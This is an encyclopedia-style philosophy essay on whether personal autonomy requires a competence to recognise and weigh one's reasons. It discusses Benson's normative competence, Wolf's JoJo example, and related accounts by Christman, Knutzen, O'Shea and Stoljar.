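# Critical competence as a condition of autonomy: recognising the reasons one acts on

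## What it means to ask whether autonomous agents must recognise their reasons

Critical competence is a proposed condition of personal autonomy. According to the proposal, people govern themselves only if they can detect the reasons that bear on what they might do, appreciate the force of those reasons and apply them to their options. The philosopher Paul Benson defended a version of this proposal in papers from 1987 onwards, calling the capacity "normative competence". He allowed that someone who has it can still judge badly. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy needs such a capacity, partly because they mean several different things by "recognising one's reasons".

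One of Benson's examples, from 1991, is an eighteen-year-old college student who does excellent work, has many friends and leads an active, demanding life. But she regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", so she spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, her make-up and the shape of her body, though nobody forces her to. One plausible reading, which Natalie Stoljar offers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, is that the student has absorbed the fashion industry's norm that a person's worth depends on her appearance, and that without this norm she would not want so many beauty treatments. Although she is plainly intelligent and does what she wants to do, Benson thought her self-government was incomplete because she lacked part of the competence to judge the reasons for and against what she does.

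### Autonomy, freedom and responsibility

Autonomy is self-government, which means acting on motives, values or reasons that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts such motives with those produced by manipulative or distorting external forces. It is hard to say what counts as "external", because outside influences shape everyone's values. Copp points out in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that without a culture, a family and friends we might have had no values at all. He concludes that not having chosen her values does not undermine a child's autonomy.

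But some upbringings do raise doubts. Wald's master's thesis, *Barriers to Self-Rule* (2010), compares Bill, who values helping the poor because his parents stressed compassion, with Judy, who thinks that women should obey their husbands because her upbringing took this for granted. Few people would doubt that Bill's value is his own, but many would doubt that Judy's is hers, although upbringing explains both. Benson's student is in Judy's position. The problem cannot be that she got her norm from other people, because Bill got his value that way too.

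Autonomy can be local, concerning a single choice, desire or trait, or global, concerning a person's life as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on autonomy gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous people but may be unable to control their smoking. Diana Meyers similarly distinguishes deciding well in particular situations from deciding large questions, such as whether to have children or pursue a career. She thinks an oppressive upbringing harms the ability to decide the large questions but may leave the ability to decide well in particular situations intact. The student looks more like the smoker, since the doubt is about her hours at the mirror and not her choice of degree, though a mistaken idea of what she is worth could easily affect other decisions.

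Freedom of action concerns whether anything stops a person from doing what she wants and, on some views, whether she has the means to do it, while autonomy concerns the wants themselves. Wald uses "autonomy" broadly enough to cover both, but his cases illustrate the difference. Apartheid barred Black South Africans from political office, frustrating those who had political ambitions. A woman from a highly conservative community who sincerely wants only to be a housewife and mother meets no such obstacle, but people still wonder about her autonomy because they wonder how she came to want so little else. Nobody prevents the student from leaving her hair alone, so she has freedom of action even if she lacks autonomy.

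The question is also separate from whether anyone should blame the student. It is not obvious that moral responsibility and autonomy always go together. Susan Wolf imagined a man, JoJo, raised by a sadistic tyrant to share the tyrant's values. Such a childhood may excuse him from full responsibility for his cruelty, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Stoljar warns that it may be too quick to conclude that his acts are not his own. She reports that Benson revised his early account to keep the two ideas separate. The student's case is useful here because she has done nothing blameworthy.

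### Reasons that count and reasons that move

The word "reason" has two relevant uses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action, whether or not the agent notices it. A gas leak in a kitchen is a reason not to strike a match there, even for a cook who can't smell the gas. A motivating reason is the consideration on which the agent acts. If the cook strikes a match to light the stove, his motivating reason is to light the stove, and the gas plays no part in his thinking.

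Often the same consideration is both a normative and a motivating reason, as when someone smells the gas and leaves. But the two can differ, as the student's case shows. If she is short of money, that is a normative reason against another treatment even when she is not thinking about it. Her motivating reason for having the treatment may be that she would be worth more as a person with straighter hair, but if that is false, it gives her no normative reason to have it.

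The demand that an autonomous agent recognise her reasons could mean that she must be able to see what counts for and against her action, or that she must know what moved her. Benson's condition is the first of these.

### Four abilities

Seeing what counts is itself more than one ability, and it helps to take the student through them.

First, she has to notice the relevant facts, and there is little sign that she fails to. She presumably knows how much money and how many evenings the treatments take, and she knows her marks and her friends.

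Next, she has to see that a fact counts. Someone can know a fact and still miss its bearing on a decision. The student could list her achievements accurately and never take them as evidence of her worth, which she thinks depends on her looks. She can also make the opposite mistake, treating the texture of her hair as relevant to her worth when it isn't.

Then she has to weigh the considerations she accepts as reasons. She might grant that sleep, money and study all matter, and that friendship reveals more about a person than a haircut does, yet still put appearance first every time. Stoljar writes that the student treats norms of beauty as "important and perhaps overriding" reasons, and the two adjectives describe different faults. She fails to see what counts if she gives importance to something that has none, whereas letting a minor consideration override all the others is a failure of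 weighing.

Finally, recognising her reasons could mean knowing which consideration actually moved her. The student may tell her friends that she enjoys doing her hair when she really does it out of shame. Or she may know exactly why she does it, say so frankly, and find nothing wrong with the thought that she is worth less without the right look. She would then understand her own motives completely but still be unable to see what matters. The reverse is also possible. She could judge well how much looks matter, and give a friend sensible advice about it, without knowing that she does her own hair out of shame.

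Benson's 1990 definition covers the first three of these abilities. It requires agents to be aware of the standards that apply to them, appreciate those standards and use them to assess their options. It does not require agents to know their own motives.

Wald examines an example of Bernard Berofsky's in which two brothers, Jean and George, start painting to please their third-grade teacher. Jean outgrows the motive, and what he paints as an adult depends on the painting itself. George's colours, subjects and styles still follow from the old attachment. Berofsky counts only Jean as autonomous in his painting. Wald asks what is wrong in George's case. One possible answer is that he acts on a motive from his past regardless of his present circumstances. To test this, Wald supposes instead that George paints because he promised his dying mother that he would. This motive is just as backward-looking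 and rigid, yet it seems that someone could take on such a promise autonomously. A better answer is that George does not know why he paints and would disown the motive if he found out. If so, one can explain what is wrong without judging which reasons for painting are good.

The example also does not fit easily with the definition of a motivating reason. If George is unaware that he paints for his teacher, it is odd to say that he paints "in the light of" that consideration, and some philosophers would call his attachment to the teacher a mere cause of his painting. The ability at issue is therefore best understood broadly, as knowing what produced one's action, whether or not it counts as a reason.

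Benson's description leaves out facts that determine how much of this the student lacks. Suzy Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* describes two young women whose older partners tell them they would be more attractive with larger breasts. After reflecting, Julie ends the relationship and Meredith decides to have implants. Killmister expects most people to call Julie autonomous and to have some doubts about Meredith. She also leaves out details, and does so deliberately, because one way to assess a theory of autonomy is to look at what further information we would need to reach a verdict using it.

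Whether Benson's student recognises her reasons depends partly on whether she believes the beauty norm at all. Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, reports Elizabeth Sperry's argument that women who follow a sexist norm may only be bargaining with people who hold it. A student who thought the beauty norm was nonsense, but straightened her hair because her job interviewers took it seriously, would recognise her reasons rather well. The low opinion Benson's student has of herself suggests that she is not bargaining in this way, but others who behave exactly as she does might be.

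### Having a capacity and using it

Having the capacity to judge reasons is different from exercising it successfully, just as a fluent speaker who makes a grammatical slip can still speak the language. Joel Feinberg included this distinction among the meanings of "autonomy", which he said could refer to the capacity to govern oneself or the actual condition of self-government, as well as to a personal ideal or a set of rights.

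Benson's proposed condition concerns the capacity to recognise reasons. Competent people, he wrote, "can choose what is unreasonable or wrong or value what is bad". So if the student is wrong about the importance of her hair, that alone does not show that she lacks competence. To tell a mistake from an incapacity, one would have to know how she responds when the reasons or her circumstances change.

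Other philosophers require more. Wald reads Berofsky as requiring that the actual features of a situation guide the agent, and contrasts this with Wolf's requirement that the agent merely be able to follow the right reasons. But if good reasons must guide an action for it to be autonomous, then, awkwardly, nobody can autonomously act badly or even foolishly. Benson calls getting things right "orthonomy", or right rule, and distinguishes it from self-rule. Most people would want to keep this distinction, if only because they want their mistakes to count as their own.

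### Kinds of theory

Philosophers usually sort theories of autonomy by how far they restrict what an autonomous person may value. Procedural accounts, also called content-neutral accounts, make autonomy depend on how the agent reflects, whatever she values. Harry Frankfurt asks whether she wholeheartedly identifies with her desire, and John Christman asks whether she would feel alienated from it if she considered how she came to have it. On these accounts, the student's beauty regime is autonomous if she passes such a test.

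Strongly substantive accounts hold that some preferences cannot be autonomous because of their content. On these accounts, a preference for slavery or subservience is not autonomous, however carefully the person has thought about it. The student's desire might not be autonomous for the same kind of reason, since it rests on a norm that demeans her.

Weakly substantive accounts fall between procedural and strongly substantive ones. They build in some value, often an attitude to oneself, without directly restricting what the agent may prefer. Carolyn McLeod, for instance, requires a justified trust in one's own competence and moral integrity. On her account, a student could autonomously choose any number of treatments if they had this trust, but without it they might not be autonomous even in refusing them.

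Authors use "normative competence" for different things, so competence accounts are easy to misplace on this scale. Lee discusses a version from Stoljar that requires true beliefs as well as critical reflection, and treats it as strongly substantive. Benson's version requires only an ability, and he insisted that it places no direct limit on what a competent person may want.

### Why relational theorists raised the question

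Relational autonomy is a family of theories on which social relations help cause, or partly make up, a person's autonomy. Most of them come from feminist philosophers, who faced the difficulty that oppression does not usually make people ill and often works without direct coercion. Uma Narayan proposes that a choice is autonomous as long as a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without literal coercion by others. The student is autonomous by that test, and so are most women who live by norms that subordinate them. Narayan has good grounds for choosing such an undemanding test. She wants to limit the state's power to interfere with voluntary choices, and she objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy".

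Many relational theorists still thought that the student had lost something, and a test like Narayan's cannot identify what. Procedural accounts have a similar problem, since a norm that someone absorbed early may shape the reflection that is supposed to test it. The idea that autonomous agents must be able to recognise their reasons offered a way to describe the loss. An oppressive norm might damage a person's ability to see which considerations matter, even if it leaves her intelligence and powers of reflection intact.

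The answer has practical consequences, which is partly why the dispute has lasted. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, identifies two purposes for which feminists want the concept of autonomy: to describe a character worth having under oppression, and to limit paternalism, or interference with people for their own good. These purposes support different conclusions about the student. Someone who wants an ideal of character has reason to say that she falls short of autonomy, while someone who wants to protect her from interference has reason to say that she is already autonomous enough to decide for herself how to spend her evenings.

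## Benson's account: a fallible competence to judge one's actions by reasons

Paul Benson, a philosopher at the University of Dayton, came to the question through an older problem about free will. Traditional theories of freedom hold that people act freely only if they could have done otherwise. In his doctoral dissertation, *Freedom and Criticism* (1984), Benson accepted that free agents have this ability, but thought it could not be what distinguishes them, because anyone who acts intentionally has it too. He suggested looking instead at their ability to criticise what they might do by the standards that apply to it.

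Benson set two conditions for acting freely. People must "competently criticize" the courses of action they take, or have control over their failure to do so. They must also have control over whether they act as they do, which means that their conduct would follow the practical judgments they might reach if they reflected critically. These conditions can fail separately. Benson's student, who spends so much on her appearance, lacks control if she would always keep her beauty appointments even after concluding on reflection that the treatment was a waste of money. Her behaviour then looks compulsive. An occasional lapse would be mere weakness of will, which Benson took to be exceptional by nature. If she would cancel as soon as she reached that conclusion but can't reach it, she has control but lacks the competence to criticise.

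That competence became central to three articles: "Freedom and Value" (1987), "Feminist Second Thoughts about Free Agency" (1990) and "Autonomy and Oppressive Socialization" (1991). The name "critical competence" is closer to the dissertation's wording than to the articles' term, "normative competence". Knutzen (2020) observes in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* that the two earlier articles are about freedom, but other philosophers often cite them as a model for theories of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them the same way, on the ground that Benson understood free agency as agency that is one's own.

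### What a competent agent can do

According to a note in *The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory* (Charles, 2006), Benson set three requirements for a free action in 1987. The action must be intentional, show the agent's normative competence, and be capable of disclosing something about her to people who evaluate it. He understood this competence as an ability to identify and use the norms appropriate to a particular domain. In his 1990 definition, the three abilities are awareness, appreciation and competent use of standards.

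A teacher in her first job is aware of a standard if she knows that teachers at her school keep pupils' confidences. Even a visitor could learn this rule from a notice in the staff room. To appreciate the standard, she has to see why it matters, for instance because a pupil who cannot trust her will stop asking for help. She uses it competently if, when she is about to tell a funny story at dinner, she notices that the story would reveal a pupil's secret and counts that against telling it. A teacher who knew the rule and cared about it might still fail to notice that it applied to her story.

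The abilities build on each other. Nobody can appreciate a standard she has never heard of, and someone who misses the point of a standard will apply it badly in cases the rules don't cover.

Benson thought that understanding the standards by which people judge us is as crucial to our freedom as control over what we do, because he placed at the heart of free agency "the power of our actions to reveal who we are", to ourselves and to others, when someone assesses what we do. For example, a guest might turn down a second helping in a house where refusing food is an insult, and her hosts might conclude that she looks down on them. If she doesn't know the custom, her refusal is intentional and under her control, but it reveals nothing about her attitude to them. If she does know it, her refusal reveals something true about that attitude.

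This part of the account fits freedom, or perhaps responsibility, better than it fits autonomy. Charles illustrates it with the heroines of Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *The Yellow Wallpaper* and Kate Chopin's *The Awakening*. In their societies, a woman who preferred art or a career to her family seemed unnatural, and acting on that preference would have seemed a sign of mental instability. Such a woman may understand the norms around her perfectly well, but her actions fail to reveal who she is because other people can't interpret them. Whether they understand her seems a different question from whether she governs herself. But Benson thought that she may also be unable to make sense of her own desires. That would be her own failure of recognition, so it bears directly on autonomy.

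### Other people's standards

Benson thought that people become freer by learning to recognise the standpoints from which others evaluate them. In his view, earlier theorists had misdescribed this task as identifying the motives that were really one's own and trying to make them dominate the rest. He described the competence needed to recognise others' standpoints as relational in three respects.

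The idea of disclosure implies that the competence is directed at other people, because it makes some of the agent's characteristics "present to others". A guest must know the custom to show her hosts respect or contempt, since otherwise she can only seem to.

The content of the competence also varies with the standards in question, so it isn't a single general power that a person either has or lacks. The new teacher may judge well at school but badly among her in-laws. Knutzen prefers the term "normative capacity", partly because he thinks "competence" suggests something stable and internal to the agent, and he wants to allow that the ability to use one's judgment may depend on the occasion. Benson's view already leaves some room for this, since he expected an agent's freedom to differ from one domain to another.

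Lastly, the standards belong to the particular people and institutions with whom the agent is "concretely connected by friendship, family, work, neighborhood". Benson disagreed here with Susan Wolf, who held that competent agents must be able to track objective moral reasons. On his view, social relations can cause competence, but they also provide the standards in which the agent is competent. A girl's family may make her good at arithmetic, but arithmetic would be the same without them, whereas the teacher would have no such standards to be competent in without the school and the in-laws.

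The variation between domains lets Benson answer a common complaint. *Socially Embedded Agency* (2021) reports that critics fault theories that stress how oppression impedes autonomy for "failing to vindicate the autonomy of the oppressed".

Benson could point to his 1990 discussion of enslaved women, which drew on Angela Davis's account of how they cared for their families. Slaveholders regarded these women as property and their care as something women simply did. Among the enslaved, the same work was a vital contribution because it helped them survive. Benson argued that the women could be free agents in relation to their own community's standards, even though the wider society hardly noticed those standards.

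### Competence short of perfection

In "Feminist Intuitions and the Normative Substance of Autonomy" (2005), Benson allowed that competent people make mistakes, because "competence lies some distance short of perfect evaluative perception or responsiveness". A lapse in either perception or responsiveness therefore does not show that someone lacks the competence. For example, a good judge of character may be deceived by a charming liar, and people may see that they ought to ring their mothers and not do it.

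This amounts to fallibilism about competence. By 2005 Benson had replaced his early account with one that requires a sense of one's own worth, and his remark was about normatively competent people in general, including those who meet Wolf's standard. The remark still fits the early account, because the 1990 definition consists of abilities and does not require people to use them successfully. Benson made a similar allowance in 1984, when he counted people as free even if they failed to criticise their actions, so long as they had control over that failure.

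Allowing for error also distinguishes self-rule from right rule, which matters for paternalism. If every bad decision were a failure of self-government, people who knew better could prevent it without overriding anyone's autonomy. Knutzen illustrates the distinction with Adam and Eve. One theory might count them as autonomous only if they leave the forbidden fruit alone. Another might require only that they can appreciate the reasons that bear on their choices, so they could eat the fruit autonomously even if it was unwise. Benson's theory is of this more permissive kind.

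Charles reports that Diana Meyers counted Benson's account among the "restrictive, value-saturated accounts" that limit what people can autonomously choose. Charles replies that Benson had no objection to a woman's shaving her legs or wearing make-up, but did object if she did so because she believed that her worth as a person depended on her attractiveness to men. On this reading, Benson ruled out certain beliefs as reasons for a choice, not the choice itself.

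Charles's reading is closer to the text than Meyers's, but it is still too strict if competence is fallible. If someone can value what is bad without losing her competence, she can presumably also stay competent while being wrong about her own worth, as long as she can take the reasons against her belief seriously. Benson therefore needs to show that the student lacks this ability, and showing that her belief is false is not enough.

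Benson's phrase "some distance" doesn't set a precise threshold. Someone can misjudge one friend and still be a good judge of character, but presumably not if they misjudge all their friends. The student is between these cases, because she seems to judge most things well but one thing persistently badly.

### How oppression damages competence

In 1991 Benson argued that socialisation gives many girls a gravely mistaken idea of themselves from a very early age. As a result, they become "unable to take seriously reasons there are for them to regard their appearance differently". He added that this can happen without harming their intelligence or causing a general loss of their powers of self-government. Of his three abilities, appreciation is the one mainly damaged. For example, a student could write an excellent essay on feminist criticisms of the beauty industry and never feel that they applied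 to how she sees her own appearance.

Benson did not think that every woman who follows beauty norms is in this condition. He made an exception for women who comply but recognise that the norms are coercive, as Sperry's bargaining women do.

His explanation is a causal claim about psychology, and the student's case cannot establish it. Her spending and low opinion of herself are what one would expect if she were unable to take the opposing reasons seriously, but also if she had never heard anybody challenge the norm.

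The 1990 article explains the harm differently. Benson wrote that many prevailing norms trivialise what women do and deny them dignity as full members of the community. A woman who masters such norms learns to evaluate herself by standards that count against her, and free agency then appears to her as "a self-destructive goal". If she also has standards of her own, she will feel conflicted. Benson blamed this conflict on "society's moral madness" and denied that it had to be a sign of mental illness. He thought his view could explain why it is "both difficult and possible" for women to reclaim their agency in a sexist society, according to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Paul Benson* page.

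These two accounts are hard to reconcile. In Benson's 1991 account, the problem is that oppression takes away women's competence, but the women he described in 1990 might be highly competent, and their competence is part of what hurts them.

### Why knowing the history may not help

Benson used the 1991 account against John Christman, who holds that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Christman's view seems a promising way to deal with the student, since one might think that few people would accept being taught that they are worth less without the right look.

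Benson's counterexample is a woman who has measured her value by men's reactions to her since she was very young. She then learns that she does this because of her upbringing, which served men's interests. Benson argued that she can accept this explanation and go on exactly as before, without her view of herself becoming incoherent. She evaluates her upbringing by the standard it gave her. Since she does not resist, her desire to please men passes Christman's test.

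The argument requires only that such a woman is possible. It does not show that most women would react like her. Benson could hardly claim that they would, because he hoped that women who talked about their upbringing together would come to see it differently. He showed that someone can know the history of a desire and accept it, yet still be unable to appreciate the reasons against it.

Christman can grant this and deny that it matters. He admits that, on his theory, people can autonomously want subservient or demeaning lives. He also refuses to make autonomy depend on whether the evidence supports a person's beliefs, because he thinks this would separate autonomy from self-government. So he could say that the woman governs herself by poor values. Benson still rejected this view in 2014. In a chapter abstract available on PhilPeople, he called Christman's theory "overly inclusive", though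 by then he also thought that Stoljar's theory restricted autonomy too much. To persuade anyone who sides with Christman, Benson would have to explain what the woman fails to see and by what standard this counts as a failure.

### By whose standards is the student incompetent?

The hardest objection to Benson's account is that his own student seems to meet the 1990 definition. She is aware of the norms of beauty, probably in more detail than most people. She appreciates them, since she feels bad when she falls short, and she applies them with some skill when she plans a treatment. Stoljar points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the student is competent by the prevailing norms, so anyone who calls her incompetent must be using other norms. It is unclear where Benson could get such norms.

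Some standards may be correct whatever anybody thinks of them, as Benson's language in 1991 suggests. He called women's views of themselves "gravely mistaken" and wrote of the reasons "there are" for them to think otherwise. Charles notes that Benson assumed a woman's worth should not depend on her attractiveness to men. Few readers will disagree, but the verdict on the student depends on this premise, and Benson's claim that standards come from the people around us does not support it.

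A reply closer to the 1990 article would start from the fact that the student belongs to several circles. She has many friends and does well in her studies, and presumably neither her friends nor her teachers rank her by her hair. If she cannot apply their standards to herself, she is incompetent by the standards of people with whom she is concretely connected. This reply explains what is odd about her case, which is that her own life is full of evidence she can't use. But it does not explain why her friends' standards should prevail over the fashion industry's. It also implies, strangely, that a student whose friends and family all share the beauty norm would be more autonomous than Benson's student, because she would have no other standards to fall short of, although she is in a worse position.

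Benson suggested that members of oppressed groups develop alternative norms together. He had in mind consciousness-raising, in which women meet to compare their experiences and look for common causes. Charles describes three ways Benson's theory makes sense of the practice. Women may discover that contradictory norms cause a conflict they had blamed on some fault in themselves. They may notice standpoints they had overlooked. For example, when a slave breaks farm equipment to slow the work, the master sees incompetence where her fellow slaves see resistance. Women may also form new relationships and practices in which their actions make sense to others.

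This is plausible as an account of how people recover their competence. If the student knows the arguments against the beauty norm but can't feel their force, another essay is unlikely to help her, but hearing a friend she admires describe the same shame might. Her unhappiness could also give her a reason to go to a meeting before she has any criticism of the norm to offer.

It is much less convincing as an answer to the question about standards. If the student falls short only of norms that a group has yet to create, she isn't incompetent now. Even after a group creates them, they won't apply to her until she has some connection with its members. She would then become less autonomous at her first meeting, which is the opposite of what Benson wanted.

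Groups can also develop bad norms. A circle of friends might agree on standards of beauty stricter than any magazine's, and those standards would be as new and as much their own as a feminist group's norms. We prefer the feminist group's norms because we think they are closer to the truth about what women are worth. The same is true of Benson's example from slavery. The enslaved women had an existing community with its own standards, which explains where their standpoint came from, but the slaveholders had a community too. We side with the women because they were right about the value of what they did.

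Consciousness-raising therefore works better as a way of discovering reasons than as a source of them. If so, Benson needs at least one standard that holds whether or not anyone accepts it, and in 1990 he had tried to do without any. He may not need many, since the student's case requires only that a person's worth not depend on her looks. His fallibilism also makes the commitment easier to accept, because he would use the standard to assess what she can appreciate and would leave her free to choose against it.

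Someone who wanted to avoid even this commitment might judge the student by standards she already accepts. If she would never rank her friends by their hair, she is inconsistent when she ranks herself that way. But this makes competence a matter of consistency, so a student who also ranked her friends by their hair would count as competent. Benson argued against Christman that a woman's outlook can be fully coherent while she remains unable to see what is wrong with it.

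## Accounts that require a capacity to track what is really valuable

Some philosophers openly accept a standard of value that doesn't depend on what the people around an agent believe, which Benson hoped to do without. They hold that people govern themselves only if they can recognise what is really worth doing. The main attraction of this view is that it allows for whole communities being wrong. A child raised in a mistaken community might master all its norms, and see the point of each one as her elders do, without getting any closer to knowing how to live.

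### The tyrant's son

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, gave the best-known argument for a standard of this kind. She argued against the "deep self view" of responsibility. On that view, as Faraci and Shoemaker explain in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), people are responsible for what they do if their wills govern their actions and their deep selves govern their wills. A person's deep self consists of her highest-order desires or her judgments about what is valuable. Kleptomaniacs, on this view, are not responsible for stealing, because they are alienated from the desire that moves them.

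Wolf's counterexample is JoJo, the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small, undeveloped country. JoJo grows up watching his father rule, takes him as a model and, as an adult, sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody coerces him, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a resounding yes. His deep self therefore governs his will, but Wolf thought it "dubious at best" that he is responsible for what he does.

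Like Benson's student, JoJo meets the 1990 definition of competence by the standards around him, those of his father's court. If he lacks some competence, he must lack it by a standard from outside the court.

Wolf argues that JoJo is not responsible because his deep self is not sane. She draws on the legal idea of sanity, which includes the ability to know right from wrong, and adds sanity to the deep self view as a third condition. JoJo fails this condition because his upbringing left him unable "normatively to recognize and appreciate the world for what it is". His lack of responsibility can't be explained by the fact that he didn't choose his deep self, since nobody does, and requiring that choice would require people to create themselves.

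On Wolf's view, a person's values undermine her responsibility only if they are mistaken and she cannot help having them. This explains the difference between Wald's Bill, who learned compassion from his parents, and Judy, who learned that women should obey their husbands. Perhaps neither could have turned out otherwise, but what Bill learned was true. Wolf thought that Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists whose societies had misled them were also less than fully responsible.

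Faraci and Shoemaker doubted that many people share Wolf's verdict on JoJo, since their own students always needed coaching to reach it. They gave students at Bowling Green State University different versions of the story and asked them to rate JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Students who read only that he was a sadistic dictator gave him an average of 5.8. Those who also read about his childhood, in a country now "entirely cut off from the outside world", gave him 4.77. The difference was statistically significant, but the lower score was still above the scale's midpoint, labelled "somewhat blameworthy".

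These results count against Wolf's claim about what people find intuitive, but they are weaker evidence against her theory. The students who had needed coaching resisted mainly because they found it very hard to believe JoJo couldn't see that torture was wrong. If the survey respondents had the same doubt, they were blaming a man they thought could tell right from wrong, and Wolf would blame such a man too.

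### From responsibility to autonomy

Wolf was writing about responsibility, so her argument needs a further step to apply to autonomy. She used the word "autonomy" for a Kantian kind of freedom that she rejected. But Kauppinen, in *The Social Dimension of Autonomy*, counts her view as an account of autonomy because he thinks that autonomy and accountability belong together. On his account, autonomous people form their views of what is worth doing in response to the relevant considerations, which is why others can fairly hold them to expectations and why it makes sense to argue with them. Someone who is reflective and consistent but unable to grasp the significance of her choices cannot direct her life responsibly.

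This argument depends on what the concept of autonomy is for. Kauppinen himself says that we can judge accounts of autonomy only once we have settled the concept's theoretical role. If part of that role is to pick out people whom it is appropriate to blame and argue with, JoJo falls short of autonomy. But anyone who uses the word to mean acting on one's own values has been given no reason to agree.

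In his doctoral dissertation, *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) argues more broadly that philosophers of autonomy have learned too little from work on responsibility. Most of them start by asking which of a person's attitudes are truly her own, whereas Knutzen starts from people's "capacities for discerning and conforming to substantive truths about value" and makes authenticity secondary.

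Knutzen argues that this order brings together several ideas that people associate with autonomy, including self-governance (originally a status of Greek city states), authenticity, independence from others, freedom and responsibility. He thinks a good theory should keep these ideas distinct and explain how they fit together, rather than treat one as the single true meaning of the word or leave them as a "grab bag" of unrelated concepts. He thinks the capacity to track reasons provides "a kind of master value" for doing so.

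Knutzen's account fits brainwashing well. A brainwashed woman has desires that are not really her own, she is under someone else's control, and we would hesitate to blame her for what she does. These features make sense if brainwashing damages or bypasses her ability to respond to reasons. Slavery fits less easily, because an enslaved man may see clearly what is worth doing and lack only the power to do it. Knutzen can say that the man is unable to act on what he sees, but then the man's circumstances limit his autonomy, and his judgment may be sound.

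Knutzen also discusses how people extend their control to parts of themselves that don't obey the will directly. Benson's student presumably can't just decide to feel that her friendships matter more than her hair, but she can decide whom to spend her evenings with, and over time that may change what she is able to feel.

### Self-government and good government

A more direct argument would show that governing oneself already involves some capacity to govern well. O'Shea offers one in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, starting from Philip Pettit and Michael Smith's proposal to replace the ideal of autonomy with orthonomy, or right rule. Narrow orthonomy requires that people's desires follow their conclusions about what to do. A coward fails this requirement if he concludes that he should take a risk but wants his own safety more. Most theorists of autonomy could accept narrow orthonomy. Broad orthonomy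 also requires that the conclusions themselves respond to reasons, a requirement that Pettit and Smith thought autonomy left out.

O'Shea agrees with their criticism of theories like Frankfurt's, on which people are free if they act on the desires they want to act on. Suppose a man wants to be a missionary and also wants to have that desire. His wish to have it may come from a passing whim, muddled thinking or pressure from his religious community. If so, it is unclear why that wish should have special authority over his other desires. People who merely obey whichever desires they find in themselves, at whatever level, seem to have no government at all. An ability to respond to reasons gives them a basis for acting that isn't arbitrary. O'Shea concludes that we should not abandon autonomy for orthonomy, because the capacity for good government is a condition of self-government.

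One of John Christman's objections to requirements of this sort is that if autonomous people must reason correctly by objective standards, all of us will sometimes fail, and autonomy will amount to no more than being a clear thinker. O'Shea replies that autonomy is an ideal of character which people can achieve to different degrees, so it is no objection that the ideal is demanding. He also denies that autonomy is purely intellectual, since reasons have to shape what people feel and want, and feelings such as concern often make them notice a reason.

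Christman's more serious worry was again that such requirements separate autonomy from self-government. If reason governs a person in place of her own commitments, her acting well may be reason's achievement rather than hers. O'Shea borrows Richard Arneson's example of a father who helps his son to walk in such a way that the boy is no longer walking on his own.

O'Shea responds in part that Christman has the same problem. Christman excludes people whose beliefs or desires are manifestly inconsistent, but someone who cares nothing for consistency could find that rule as alien as any other. This answer is incomplete, because a ban on obvious inconsistency leaves much more to the individual than a requirement to see what is valuable. O'Shea's better point is that the authority of reasons may come from outside us, but the ability to recognise them is our own. This ability is a large part of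 how people plan, argue and understand themselves. Someone who uses it, such as a driver who sees ice on the road and slows down, is not submitting to another person's will.

O'Shea does think that reason can be oppressive. Following Friedrich Schiller, he argues that people who constantly have to suppress their feelings to do what they should are only partly self-governing. If Benson's student had to fight the desire to go every time she cancelled a beauty appointment, she would be acting on good reasons but would still be only partly self-governing. A similar thought may be why Benson required people to appreciate standards as well as be aware of them.

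O'Shea is less clear about how much an autonomous person has to get right. He makes self-government depend on a capacity, but he also says that people realise autonomy more or less fully depending on how far they achieve the virtues of right rule. These claims are consistent if having the capacity is enough for some autonomy and using it well brings more. On that reading, someone who has the capacity but foolishly gambles away her savings still governs herself, though less fully than if she had kept them. Fallibilists may deny that she governs herself less fully, since it is hard to see what her self-government lacked if she understood the odds and chose to play.

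O'Shea's and Knutzen's accounts both require some truths about value that people can recognise. O'Shea considers the alternative, that values ultimately come from us, but rejects it for his purposes. If right rule meant only following what we already value, it would be hard to distinguish from harmony among our own attitudes, which JoJo already has. Knutzen describes the presuppositions of his view as relatively modest. They do seem modest in JoJo's case, where we need only suppose that it is wrong to torture people on a whim, but cases from ordinary life require judgments that are more disputed.

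### Women who took chances

Natalie Stoljar applied such a requirement to ordinary life in "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000). The intuition in her title is that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". Her main examples come from Kristin Luker's *Taking Chances* (1975), a study of women who could get contraception but had unwanted pregnancies and then abortions. According to Lee, the women did not become pregnant through ignorance or lack of skill. Luker argued that they were not irrational either, because they had weighed the benefits and drawbacks of contraception and decided to risk pregnancy.

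Some of the drawbacks depended on norms about women and sex. The norms in Luker's interviews included the ideas that women should not have active sex lives and that it is unseemly for a woman to plan for or initiate sex. A woman who accepts these norms believes she has a reason not to carry contraceptives. Other norms made pregnancy itself look valuable. Pregnancy and childbearing were supposed to increase a woman's worth, and a woman might improve her chances of marriage by proving her fertility to her partner or his family.

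Stoljar began by claiming that these women triggered the feminist intuition because they had internalised oppressive and misguided norms and acted on them. She then argued that the women could still pass the procedural tests of autonomy. They could endorse their desires, have coherent desires and know their own motives, and nothing need have inhibited their reflection. They could also pass counterfactual tests such as Christman's.

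If the women pass all these tests and still lack autonomy, the tests must leave something out. Stoljar argued that women who think motherhood increases their worth "accept something false", and that, having internalised the norm, "they do not have the capacity to perceive it as false". She concluded that they lack normative competence.

People who don't share the intuition can reject this argument at the start by saying that an oppressive norm makes a decision regrettable, or society unjust, but that the decision is still the woman's own. Lee says something close to this when she calls such decisions "at the very least problematic, if not nonautonomous". Stoljar needs the stronger claim that they are nonautonomous, because her conclusion about the procedural tests depends on it.

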